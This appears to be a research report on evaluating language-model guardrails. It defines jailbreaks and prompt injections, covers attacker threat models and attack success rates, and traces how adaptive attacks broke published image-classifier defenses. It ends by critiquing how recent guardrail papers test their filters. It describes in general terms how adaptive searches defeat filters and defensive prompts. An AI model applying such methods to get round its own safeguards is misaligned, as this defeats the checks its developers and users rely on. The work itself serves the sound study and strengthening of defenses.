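# Attacker knowledge and access in the evaluation of language-model guardrails

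## Guardrails, attackers and the parts of a threat model

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. Companies use them to build chat assistants, as well as agents that read email, open web pages and act for their users. A model can produce text that its developer has forbidden, such as help building a weapon, and it can follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a page it reads. A guardrail is any safeguard inside or around a language model that is meant to block harmful output or this kind of hijacking.

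Researchers test a guardrail by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. The count depends on both the guardrail and what the testers let the attacker see, know and try. The same guardrail can stop 99% of attacks in one test and 10% in another, even when both tests are done correctly.

### Where guardrails sit

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts guardrails by where they act between the user's message and the reply. Pre-filters screen the message before the model receives it. System-prompt defenses add safety rules to the developer's standing instructions to the model. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, so that the model itself refuses. Intra-process defenses monitor or alter the computation while the model is writing, and post-filters check the finished reply. A company that rents its model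 can add filters, since these need only the input and output text, but fine-tuning and internal monitors require access to the model itself.

For example, a company might offer the public an assistant with three of these layers through a chat page. Its input filter is a small classifier that gives every incoming text a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Text that passes goes to the main model, which its developer trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model answers, an output filter scores the answer and may replace it with a stock refusal. The assistant can also open web pages and read its user's email, and the input filter scores that material too.

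### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

There are two ways to attack this assistant, which differ in who the attacker is and which text the attacker controls. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types messages to get the model to produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email, and hides instructions there that make the model act against its user's intent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second* and add that jailbreaks tend to involve content dangerous to the public, while injections tend to harm a particular user, for instance by leaking private data or deleting files.

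David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. David C attributes the weakness to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and enforces no boundary between them. Older software can keep the two apart, so that a database never executes what a visitor typed into a form.

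The attacker's position matters for testing because it affects how much feedback the attacker gets. A jailbreaker reads every reply and can adjust the next message. Someone who plants text in a web page may never see what the assistant did with it, but they could open an account with the same assistant and practise there first.

Writers have used the two terms loosely. In January 2024 Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection, and in March Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The agency's later taxonomy, NIST (2025), treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and lists indirect prompt injection separately. Older papers that report results on "prompt injection" may therefore be about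 what this report calls jailbreaks.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

A threat model is the stated assumptions about an attacker under which a defense is claimed to work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses of image classifiers and other machine-learning systems, divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The guide counts the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say what result would refute the claim. Papers that present attacks must also keep to the defense's threat model if they are to refute its claim. Success by a stronger attacker than the defense is claimed to withstand is useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim.

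*ARGUS* (2025), a defense against injections hidden in images, video and audio, states its threat model under these three headings. The attacker's goal is to make an application depart from its user's instructions, for example by opening a risky link. The attacker knows what a regular user knows, including the application's external data sources and public documentation, but cannot see the model's parameters or system prompt. The attacker's main capability is to tamper with the outside material the application consumes.

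For guardrails, knowledge and capabilities divide further into four dimensions:

- What the attacker sees of the system. A white-box attacker has the parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the output. A black-box attacker sees only replies. A grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the input filter's score for each message. (Nasr and colleagues call access to scores "blackbox with logits".)
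- What the attacker knows of the guardrail. They may be unaware that the assistant has an output filter, or they may have read the paper that describes it. An attack that someone designs or tunes against a particular defense, once that defense is fixed, is an adaptive attack.
- How many attempts the attacker has. The query budget is the number of requests they may send to the defended system, and it can be one or a million.
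- Whether the attacker can spread an attack over many turns of a conversation or over many accounts. A filter that scores each message alone has no view of the whole. Cross-request monitoring, which looks at many requests or accounts together, may have one.

These dimensions are largely independent. An attacker can know the input filter's full design from a published paper and still see only refusals. Another can have the main model's parameters, because its developer released them, but know nothing about the filters the company has put around it. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" cover only the first dimension, so a paper that gives just the label leaves most of its threat model unspecified.

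### Attack success and false alarms

The usual measure of a guardrail's failure is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches under a stated number of attempts and method of judging success. If testers pick 100 harmful requests, allow ten attempts at each, and get a harmful answer to 20 of them, the rate is 20% at ten attempts. Dividing those 20 successes by 1,000 messages would give 2%, which is a different measure, so readers need to know the unit of counting to interpret a paper's figure.

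An evaluation also needs a judge to determine whether an attack succeeded. Xu and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes the model's reply and the original harmful request and returns true or false. They deliberately leave out the text the attacker sent, because it may disguise the request beyond recognition and the judge must assess whether the reply serves the original purpose. In most large tests the judge is a language model or a classifier, and it can be wrong. Nasr and colleagues found automated judges unreliable enough that they checked their successful attacks by hand.

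A guardrail can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking everything, so it also needs to be measured by its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks. In the example assistant, lowering the input filter's threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages from customers. If a million harmless messages arrive each day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 are wrongly refused. Carlini and colleagues recommend that any defense that rejects inputs come with a ROC curve, which shows this tradeoff across the whole range of thresholds, since readers can infer little about the rest of the curve from a single point.

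### The maximum over allowed attacks

What the threat model contributes to these numbers can be written down exactly. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that it allows. An "attack" here is a complete procedure: it includes every message the attacker sends within the query budget, and the rule for choosing the next message in the light of earlier replies. For harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$, let $s(a, x_i)$ be the probability that attack $a$ gets the assistant to fulfil request $x_i$. The true vulnerability of the guardrail under this threat model is then

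$$V(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A} s(a, x_i).$$

One takes the best allowed attack for each request, then averages over the requests. Carlini and colleagues give a formula of the same form for image classifiers, where the allowed attacks are small changes to a picture and the quantity maximized is the classifier's error. They note that this maximum usually can't be computed in practice. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate an average, but they may miss the maximum over a huge set because the worst case can be very rare. They give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it.

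A real test runs only a subset $B$ of the attacks in $A$. The best attack in $B$ cannot beat the best attack in $A$, so $V(B) \le V(A)$, and the test gives a lower bound on the true vulnerability. A measured rate of 1% therefore means "at least 1%", leaving aside sampling noise and errors by the judge. (Carlini and colleagues measure robustness instead of failure, so the same result appears in their guide as an upper bound.) How close the bound is to the true vulnerability depends on how hard the testers searched, which the measured rate does not show. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an experiment can do for a defense is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

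Relaxing an assumption along any of the four dimensions can raise the true vulnerability or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, because the attacker can still do everything the stricter threat model allowed. An attacker who holds the parameters can ignore them, and one with a thousand attempts can stop after the first. NIST warns that attackers who extract a model's weights can go on to launch more powerful attacks. Measured attack success rates do sometimes fall when the attacker gets more access. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a sign that the testers' white-box attack is probably faulty, since a competent one could have done whatever the black-box attack did.

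It also matters that the maximum over attacks is taken for each request before averaging across requests. Suppose one attack works on half of the requests and a second attack works on the other half. The best single attack scores 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each request scores 100%. Carlini and colleagues ask for the per-request figure. The best single attack still matters because it may be a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which others can copy without having to search for their own.

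Multiplying the miss rates of stacked layers doesn't measure how hard it is to find an input that gets through all of them. Suppose each of the example assistant's three layers misses 10% of the prompts on some list. If the misses were independent, one prompt in a thousand would get through all three, and the company might report a miss rate of 0.1%. That figure applies to the prompts on the list, but an attacker is looking for any single input that all three layers miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks kept working when they combined several guardrails.

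### How one guardrail gets 1% and 90%

Suppose a tester sends the example assistant 100 harmful requests, each wrapped in a prompt from a static attack set, which is a fixed list of attack prompts collected before the test. One gets through, and the tester reports a 1% success rate. A second tester allows 230 different attempts at each request. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{230}$, or about 90%. Both figures are correct, and they describe the same assistant.

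This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one request in the hundred is easy and the other 99 are out of reach for prompts of that type, then 230 more prompts of the same type will leave the rate at 1%. The second tester would then need something other than repetition, such as access to the input filter's scores or knowledge of how the filter works.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on whether it adapts to the defense. Nasr and colleagues tested two defensive prompting methods, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, on AgentDojo, a benchmark for injections against agents. The benchmark's static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an automated search that adapted to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both methods. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rates on the same benchmark were 2%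 for static attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The results of a guardrail evaluation depend heavily on the attacker, so evaluators have to decide which attacker to assume. Security research settled on a convention for what the attacker knows long before language models existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and should do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The telegraph had increased the number of messages an army needed to protect, and so the number of codebooks an enemy could capture. The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key.

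The mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in 1949. He answered the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system they face by calling the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He also argued that the assumption concedes less than it seems to, because if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers is in use, the choice of cipher can be treated as part of the key. Similarly, an attacker who does not know which of three commercial filters guards the example assistant is missing a key with three possible values, and can prepare for all three.

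Openness also allows outside review, an advantage that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder describe in their principle of open design, which Shostack quotes in *Friday Star Wars*. When protection depends on a key, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check whether it is adequate. If protection depends instead on attackers not knowing how the mechanism works, each outsider who inspects it reduces that protection.

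Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model, but they allow the defender to keep a small secret that is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. For the example assistant, this means testing against an attacker who knows that there are two filters, what kind of classifier each one is and how the company trained them. On a strict reading of the principle, the attacker also knows the filters' parameters, because retraining a classifier takes far more work than changing a password.

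## Image-classifier defenses that were published and then broken

Researchers spent years trying to defend image classifiers before they turned to language models. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "airplane". Many teams published defenses with good test results, and other teams then showed that most of these defenses gave little or no protection. Three large re-evaluations, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, explain in detail how the original tests went wrong.

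### Adversarial examples and the bounded attacker

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Suppose a classifier $f$ puts picture $x$ in its correct class $y$. An altered picture $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y,$$

where $D$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the threat model allows. Two common distances are $L_2$, the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, and $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single value. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The attacker may then move each color value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and the altered picture looks the same to a person.

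White-box attackers find such pictures by following the gradient. They choose an objective, a number that should rise as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and then change the picture step by step to increase it. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack of this kind, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the objective and $\alpha$ the step size. Each step moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the objective, and $P$ pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. Testers report the classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high, just as it makes a guardrail's attack success rate too low.

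Real attackers seldom face such a limit. Someone trying to get an indecent picture past a filter has no reason to change each value by at most 8 steps. Carlini and colleagues accept that the bounded attacker is a poor match for real threats. They still find it useful because its rules are precise and because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

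### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

By 2017 several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

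One of the ten, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, adds a class for adversarial examples to the classifier. The developer generates these examples from the training pictures and retrains the classifier to label them as that class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this detector caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacker's pictures. The classifier labelled half of the remaining 1.5% correctly, so fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeded.

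Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm using gradients from the retrained classifier instead of the original one, and it succeeded every time. The average $L_2$ distance between the original and altered pictures rose by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

The limited-knowledge attacker did almost as well, with 98% success. It trained a separate copy of the defended classifier on different data, attacked the copy and reused the resulting pictures against the real one. The average distance was 5.3, more than twice what the perfect-knowledge attacker needed, so keeping the parameters secret made the attack harder. But the same procedure needed a distance of 5.1 against a classifier with no detector, so the detector increased the distance by only about 4%.

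Some detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them, because their developers had tested them only on weak attacks. One detector that reads the classifier's internal layers caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector worked on MNIST because the edges of MNIST pictures are almost always black and the attacks had left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, it could not tell altered pictures from ordinary ones.

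The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected any picture on which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They would have reported a far stronger defense if they had stopped there, but they traced the failure to an objective that gradient descent could not improve reliably, wrote a different one and reached 98% success. The new attack had to change CIFAR-10 pictures about five times as much as usual, though the changes remained invisible. They called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

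### Obfuscated gradients

Testing against strong gradient-based attacks soon became normal, and new defenses appeared that seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and that their developers claimed held against white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Such defenses make gradients less useful for guiding an attack, but they don't remove the adversarial examples, which an attacker could still find with another search method.

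Gradients can become useless in three ways. They can be missing or wrong because part of the defense is not a smooth function, they can vary randomly between runs, or they can shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large over a very long computation.

Thermometer encoding, a defense that is not smooth, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of these digits, so the attacker has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding to compute the classifier's answer but replaced it with a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. The gradients were slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% under the developers' own attack.

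Attackers broke randomized defenses by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and averaging the gradient reduced that to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, without giving the attacker anything that the original papers had ruled out. Their attack worked 45% of the time against the partly broken defense, which rebuilds each picture with a generative model.

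Some of the original papers contained evidence that their tests were faulty. The developers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on attacked pictures. The classifier kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on pictures they had made to fool a different model. The white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% with a better white-box attack.

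They list other warning signs of the same kind: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or the success rate stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the picture without limit. An attacker with no limit can replace any picture with another, so the attack should always succeed.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

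These findings changed how researchers tested defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defenses whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in the 2017 re-evaluation to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they chose from three leading conferences, using only techniques other researchers had already published. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

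The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the defenses. The $L_\infty$ limit was about 8/255 in every case except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | Original test | Re-test | What the original test lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Gradients averaged over a wider area |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | A numerically stable objective |
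| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Enough steps, and a different kind of attack |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 35% | 15% | Averaging over the defense's randomness |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 44% | The defense's mixing step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | An objective that tracked success |

A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defense without fully adapting it to the new one. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its developers used the smooth substitute from the 2018 re-evaluation to get a gradient through the reconstruction, but they did not average over the random deletions. Adding the averaging cut accuracy from 35% to 15%.

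Other tests used an objective that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success, so even a perfect search could fail. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector and rejects a picture if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The developers' attack rewarded a high score from any wrong class's detector, although only the detector for the predicted class mattered. In a second version of the defense, the class with the highest detector score is the prediction, and an attack could improve its objective by raising all the scores equally, which left the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, which cut accuracy from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second.

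Some attacks left out part of the defense. Mixup inference blends each picture with several others and averages the classifier's answers. Its developers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting pictures, but they did not include the blending in the search. When an attack included the blending, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same classifier scored without blending. Another defense compresses each picture before classifying it, but its developers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both parts together had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

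Some developers stopped testing their defenses too early. Ensemble diversity, for example, trains several classifiers to disagree in their less likely answers. Tripling the attack's step size cut the defense's accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 250 reduced it to 10%, three repeats reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack eliminated the rest.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. In the reviews posted on NeurIPS's page for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), one referee pointed out that most of the thirteen did not rely on adversarial training. Another, a security researcher, objected that "white-box" was too vague a description of the attacker and wanted the paper to specify whether the attacker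 could obtain gradients, scores, class labels or training data, and how much of each.

### The 2019 guide, AutoAttack and RobustBench

The guide by Carlini and colleagues appeared between the second and third re-evaluations. Its central advice is that developers who finish a defense should then try as hard as they can to break it. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks on earlier defenses. According to the guide, there is also no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against them. The guide reports that they regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing their paper to support this threat model.

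The guide turns past mistakes into a checklist. Testers should confirm that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate, try attacks that use no gradients, and attack the model without the defense to check that the attack works. They should also release their code and trained models; the 2018 team had spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defenses as evaluating them. The guide warns against following the list mechanically, since a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses fail at least one.

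Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guide could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand, so they built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Three follow gradients and one uses only the classifier's scores. A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

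AutoAttack, a standard tool that its designers had not adapted to any of the defenses, gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Many published figures therefore contained errors that a routine check would have caught.

Routine testing with AutoAttack can still make a defense look much stronger than it is. AutoAttack left a k-Winners Take All model with 18.5% accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defense left one with 0.16%. They note that AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject inputs. They argue that no automatic tool can be enough, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack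 only as a minimal test.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack that lets readers compare defenses under the same attacks and limits. The maintainers invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, since developers might otherwise tune their defenses to AutoAttack. AutoAttack is still in use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and tests each of its models with AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

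Language models may reduce how much of this work needs a human expert. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark (2025) measures how well they can write attacks on published image defenses without help. A model that solved it would be evidence against the claim that adaptive attacks always need to be designed by hand, and thorough testing would take much less human effort.

### Adversarial training and certified bounds

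Adversarial training came through all of this better than any other approach. In the version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues developed, the training program attacks the current classifier at every step and trains it on the results. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

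The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a change $\delta$ within the limit. The developer then chooses model weights that minimize this loss, which is the outer minimum. Training therefore reduces an approximation of the worst case that evaluators try to measure, without hiding the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the developers' claims for this method, which had 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their tests. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a model of this type, its estimated robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The protection is modest, but the original estimate was nearly right.

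Later models resist attacks much better. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so the attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the limit, compared with undefended models of the same or similar design.

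Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used during training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on $L_\infty$ attacks gives only limited protection against attacks measured by other distances. The training attack also has to be strong. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, below the 47% of adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained it on an attack that the encoding weakened. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with ME-Net, which reached 32% when combined with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone gave over 40% on the same type of network.

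A certified bound rests on a proof that, for a particular picture, no change within the limit can alter the classifier's answer. Attacks give an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy and certificates give a lower one, so using both can narrow the range in which the true figure lies. In an MNIST example from Croce and Hein, the developers of one model had proved that its robust accuracy on the test pictures was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the measured figure to 93.96%. The true value lies between these numbers, so the 96.38% that the developers had measured with their own attacks was too high.

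Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind cover only specific images and don't guarantee robustness on new ones. The proofs usually work only on networks designed to make them possible, and in 2019 the best uncertified defenses had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anyone could prove.

### Differences between images and text

Developers of language-model guardrails can make the same mistakes by reusing old attacks, choosing a poor objective or leaving part of the system out of the test. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve published defenses for language models. The remedies are harder to transfer because they rely on features of the image setting that text lacks.

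The most important difference between image classifiers and guardrails is the limit on the attacker. For images, anyone can check whether a change stays within 8/255 per pixel, so the set of allowed attacks is exact. A jailbreak can be any message, and no accepted distance separates the allowed messages from the rest. This makes it hard to say what a certified bound for a guardrail should cover. Adversarial training also has no small, well-defined region to search, and training on one family of attacks may not protect against others.

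Text is also discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different, so a gradient describes small changes that the attacker can't make. Carlini and colleagues give discrete inputs as one reason image defenses are often hard to apply to language. Discrete inputs also make attacks harder to automate. A failed gradient-based search is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a guardrail than for an image classifier, where such searches normally work well.

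Attack success is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A picture of a truck has a correct label, and an attack succeeds if the classifier gives another one. *Position* (2025), an essay on research into attacks on machine learning, argues that the field's problems have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate with language models, which have no single well-defined task to secure. Two papers that use different judges to score the same replies may report different attack success rates.

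Testers of guardrails also lack a check that testers of image classifiers have on their own work. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always succeed, for instance by turning it solid gray, so an unlimited attack that fails on any image must be faulty. Text attacks have no such guarantee, so when one gets no harmful answers from a language model, the guardrail may be working, the attack may be weak, or the model may lack the information to answer.

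Most of these image experiments gave the attacker a private copy of the model and thousands of free steps, whereas companies that host an assistant can charge for requests, limit them and close accounts. Some image defenses checked for runs of similar queries, but the three re-evaluations focused on models that classify each input separately.

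## What guardrail papers say about their attacker, and what they test

The threat model in a guardrail paper can allow the attacker much more than the experiments do. For example, researchers may assume an attacker who reads every refusal and retries without limit, but then test the guardrail only on a static attack set. Six works from 2025 and 2026 show where such gaps arise.

Two of the six papers propose a new filter. *GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) proposes a classifier that screens prompts before the main model reads them. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that summarizes each request, rebuilds it from the summary alone, and blocks the request if the rebuilt version lacks something important.

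The other four papers compare existing guardrails. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 of them alone and in combination. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of 11. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six that work on the user's input. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against five guardrails as part of their survey.

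The six works in this sample were hand-picked. They cover filters, defensive prompts, safety training and monitors of internal signals, but a count over six works can't be used to estimate how common a fault is in the whole field. The audit adds six older guardrails, and the descriptions below of their design and original results rely on the auditors' account.

| Work | What the attacker sees | Knows the guardrail? | Queries | Turns | Attacks run |
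|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forough and colleagues | Replies | Not stated; internals hidden | Unlimited | Many allowed | Labelled prompts that two attack tools generated in advance |
| Yin and colleagues | Replies and refusals | Not stated; internals hidden | No limit stated | One prompt at a time | 3,672 fixed prompts, then three automated attacks on the defended system |
| Luo and Han | Replies | Not stated | 5 to 80 per harmful request | One | 19 attacks on undefended models, then five representative ones on defended models |
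| Xu and colleagues | Replies, or parameters and gradients | Not stated | No limit stated | One or many | 13 attacks, one of them multi-turn |
| Pratap and colleagues | Replies | No | No limit stated | One or four | 100 fixed prompts, and four-turn conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | No attacker described | – | – | – | Plainly worded unsafe questions |

Only Pratap and colleagues explicitly state whether the attacker knows which guardrail is in place. Forough and colleagues say that the attacker cannot see GuardNet's intermediate features, but they don't say whether the attacker has read the paper and knows how the filter works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, evaluators would assume that the attacker does know.

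The "Threat Model" section in Zhang and colleagues' paper describes what the guardrail should achieve and what control its operator has, but not the attacker. They measure effectiveness by the share of unsafe questions that a model answers when asked directly, with no jailbreak. This matters little for their main subject, the drawbacks of guardrails for ordinary users, but it means that their ranking doesn't measure resistance to attack. Self-Defend, in which a model examines the request before answering, came first on five of the six models and cut the rate on one of them from 15% to 0.5%, but these results cover only direct questions.

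### Unlimited queries and prompts generated in advance

GuardNet turns a prompt into a graph whose nodes are tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Links join tokens that are adjacent, grammatically related or strongly associated by a separate language model. A neural network scores the whole graph. If the score is above a threshold, a second network picks out the suspicious tokens, masks them and sends the rest of the prompt to the main model.

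Forough and colleagues allow their attacker to send unlimited queries, read every reply, use automated search, paraphrase, and spread an attack over a staged dialogue. The only restriction on format is the model's maximum input length.

In the main GuardNet experiment, the researchers ran two attack tools against Llama 2, a 2023 model, without GuardNet in front of it. They labelled the resulting prompts, mixed them with harmless ones and split each of three datasets into five parts. They trained GuardNet on four parts and tested it on the fifth, rotating which part they held out. GuardNet caught 99.6% of the attack prompts in one dataset and all of them in the other two. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 94.8% and 99.8%.

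GuardNet was trained on output from the same tools that produced the test prompts. Another experiment trained the filter on prompts built around film reviews and tested it on prompts built around financial news, and vice versa, but one tool had made both sets. An attacker with unlimited queries would keep changing a blocked prompt until a version passed, and the cross-validation does not include such a search.

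Detection also differs from attack success, because the main model still receives a masked version of each prompt that GuardNet flags, and it may refuse prompts that GuardNet misses. Measuring the attack success rate would require sending the prompts through the whole system and judging the replies.

Yin and colleagues come closer to testing the attacker they describe. Their threat model writes the attacker's aim as

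$$\sup_{Q} \Pr\big[\text{the guardrail passes } Q \text{ and the reply is harmful}\big],$$

where $Q$ can be any prompt. This is a maximum over attacks, like the true vulnerability $V(A)$ defined earlier. Their main results are averages over fixed prompts. On nine sets of attack prompts, DoubtProbe reduced the average success rate from 23.7% to 3.3%, while wrongly refusing 1.9% of harmless requests.

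The success rate was zero on six of the nine sets, 0.1% on another, 4.9% on another, and 24.9% on a set of role-play templates known as DAN. An attacker who used only the most effective set would have a success rate more than seven times the average.

Yin and colleagues say they used fixed prompts so that every guardrail they compared would face the same test. They then ran three automated attacks that revise their prompts based on the defended system's responses. On 100 harmful requests, these attacks succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time. The attack that reached 10% had also supplied one of the fixed sets, whose prompts succeeded 4.9% of the time. The 10% and 4.9% figures are only roughly comparable because the requests and the rule for counting a success differed.

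These three attacks are general-purpose. An attack designed around DoubtProbe's two checks might do better, as happened with most of the image defenses. The adaptive test covered only DoubtProbe, so its lead over the nine rival methods was measured only on the fixed prompts.

### Single-message attacks in CASCADE

Luo and Han study only direct, black-box, single-turn attacks, in which the user sends one self-contained message and sees only the reply. They argue that whatever works in this restrictive setting also works for attackers with more freedom, so they consider it the most useful setting for practical advice.

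This argument is sound only when a guardrail fails the test. A guardrail that fails against single messages also fails against any attacker who can send them, but one that stops every single-message attack may stop no multi-turn attacks. Luo and Han acknowledge that multi-turn jailbreaks pose substantial risks outside their threat model.

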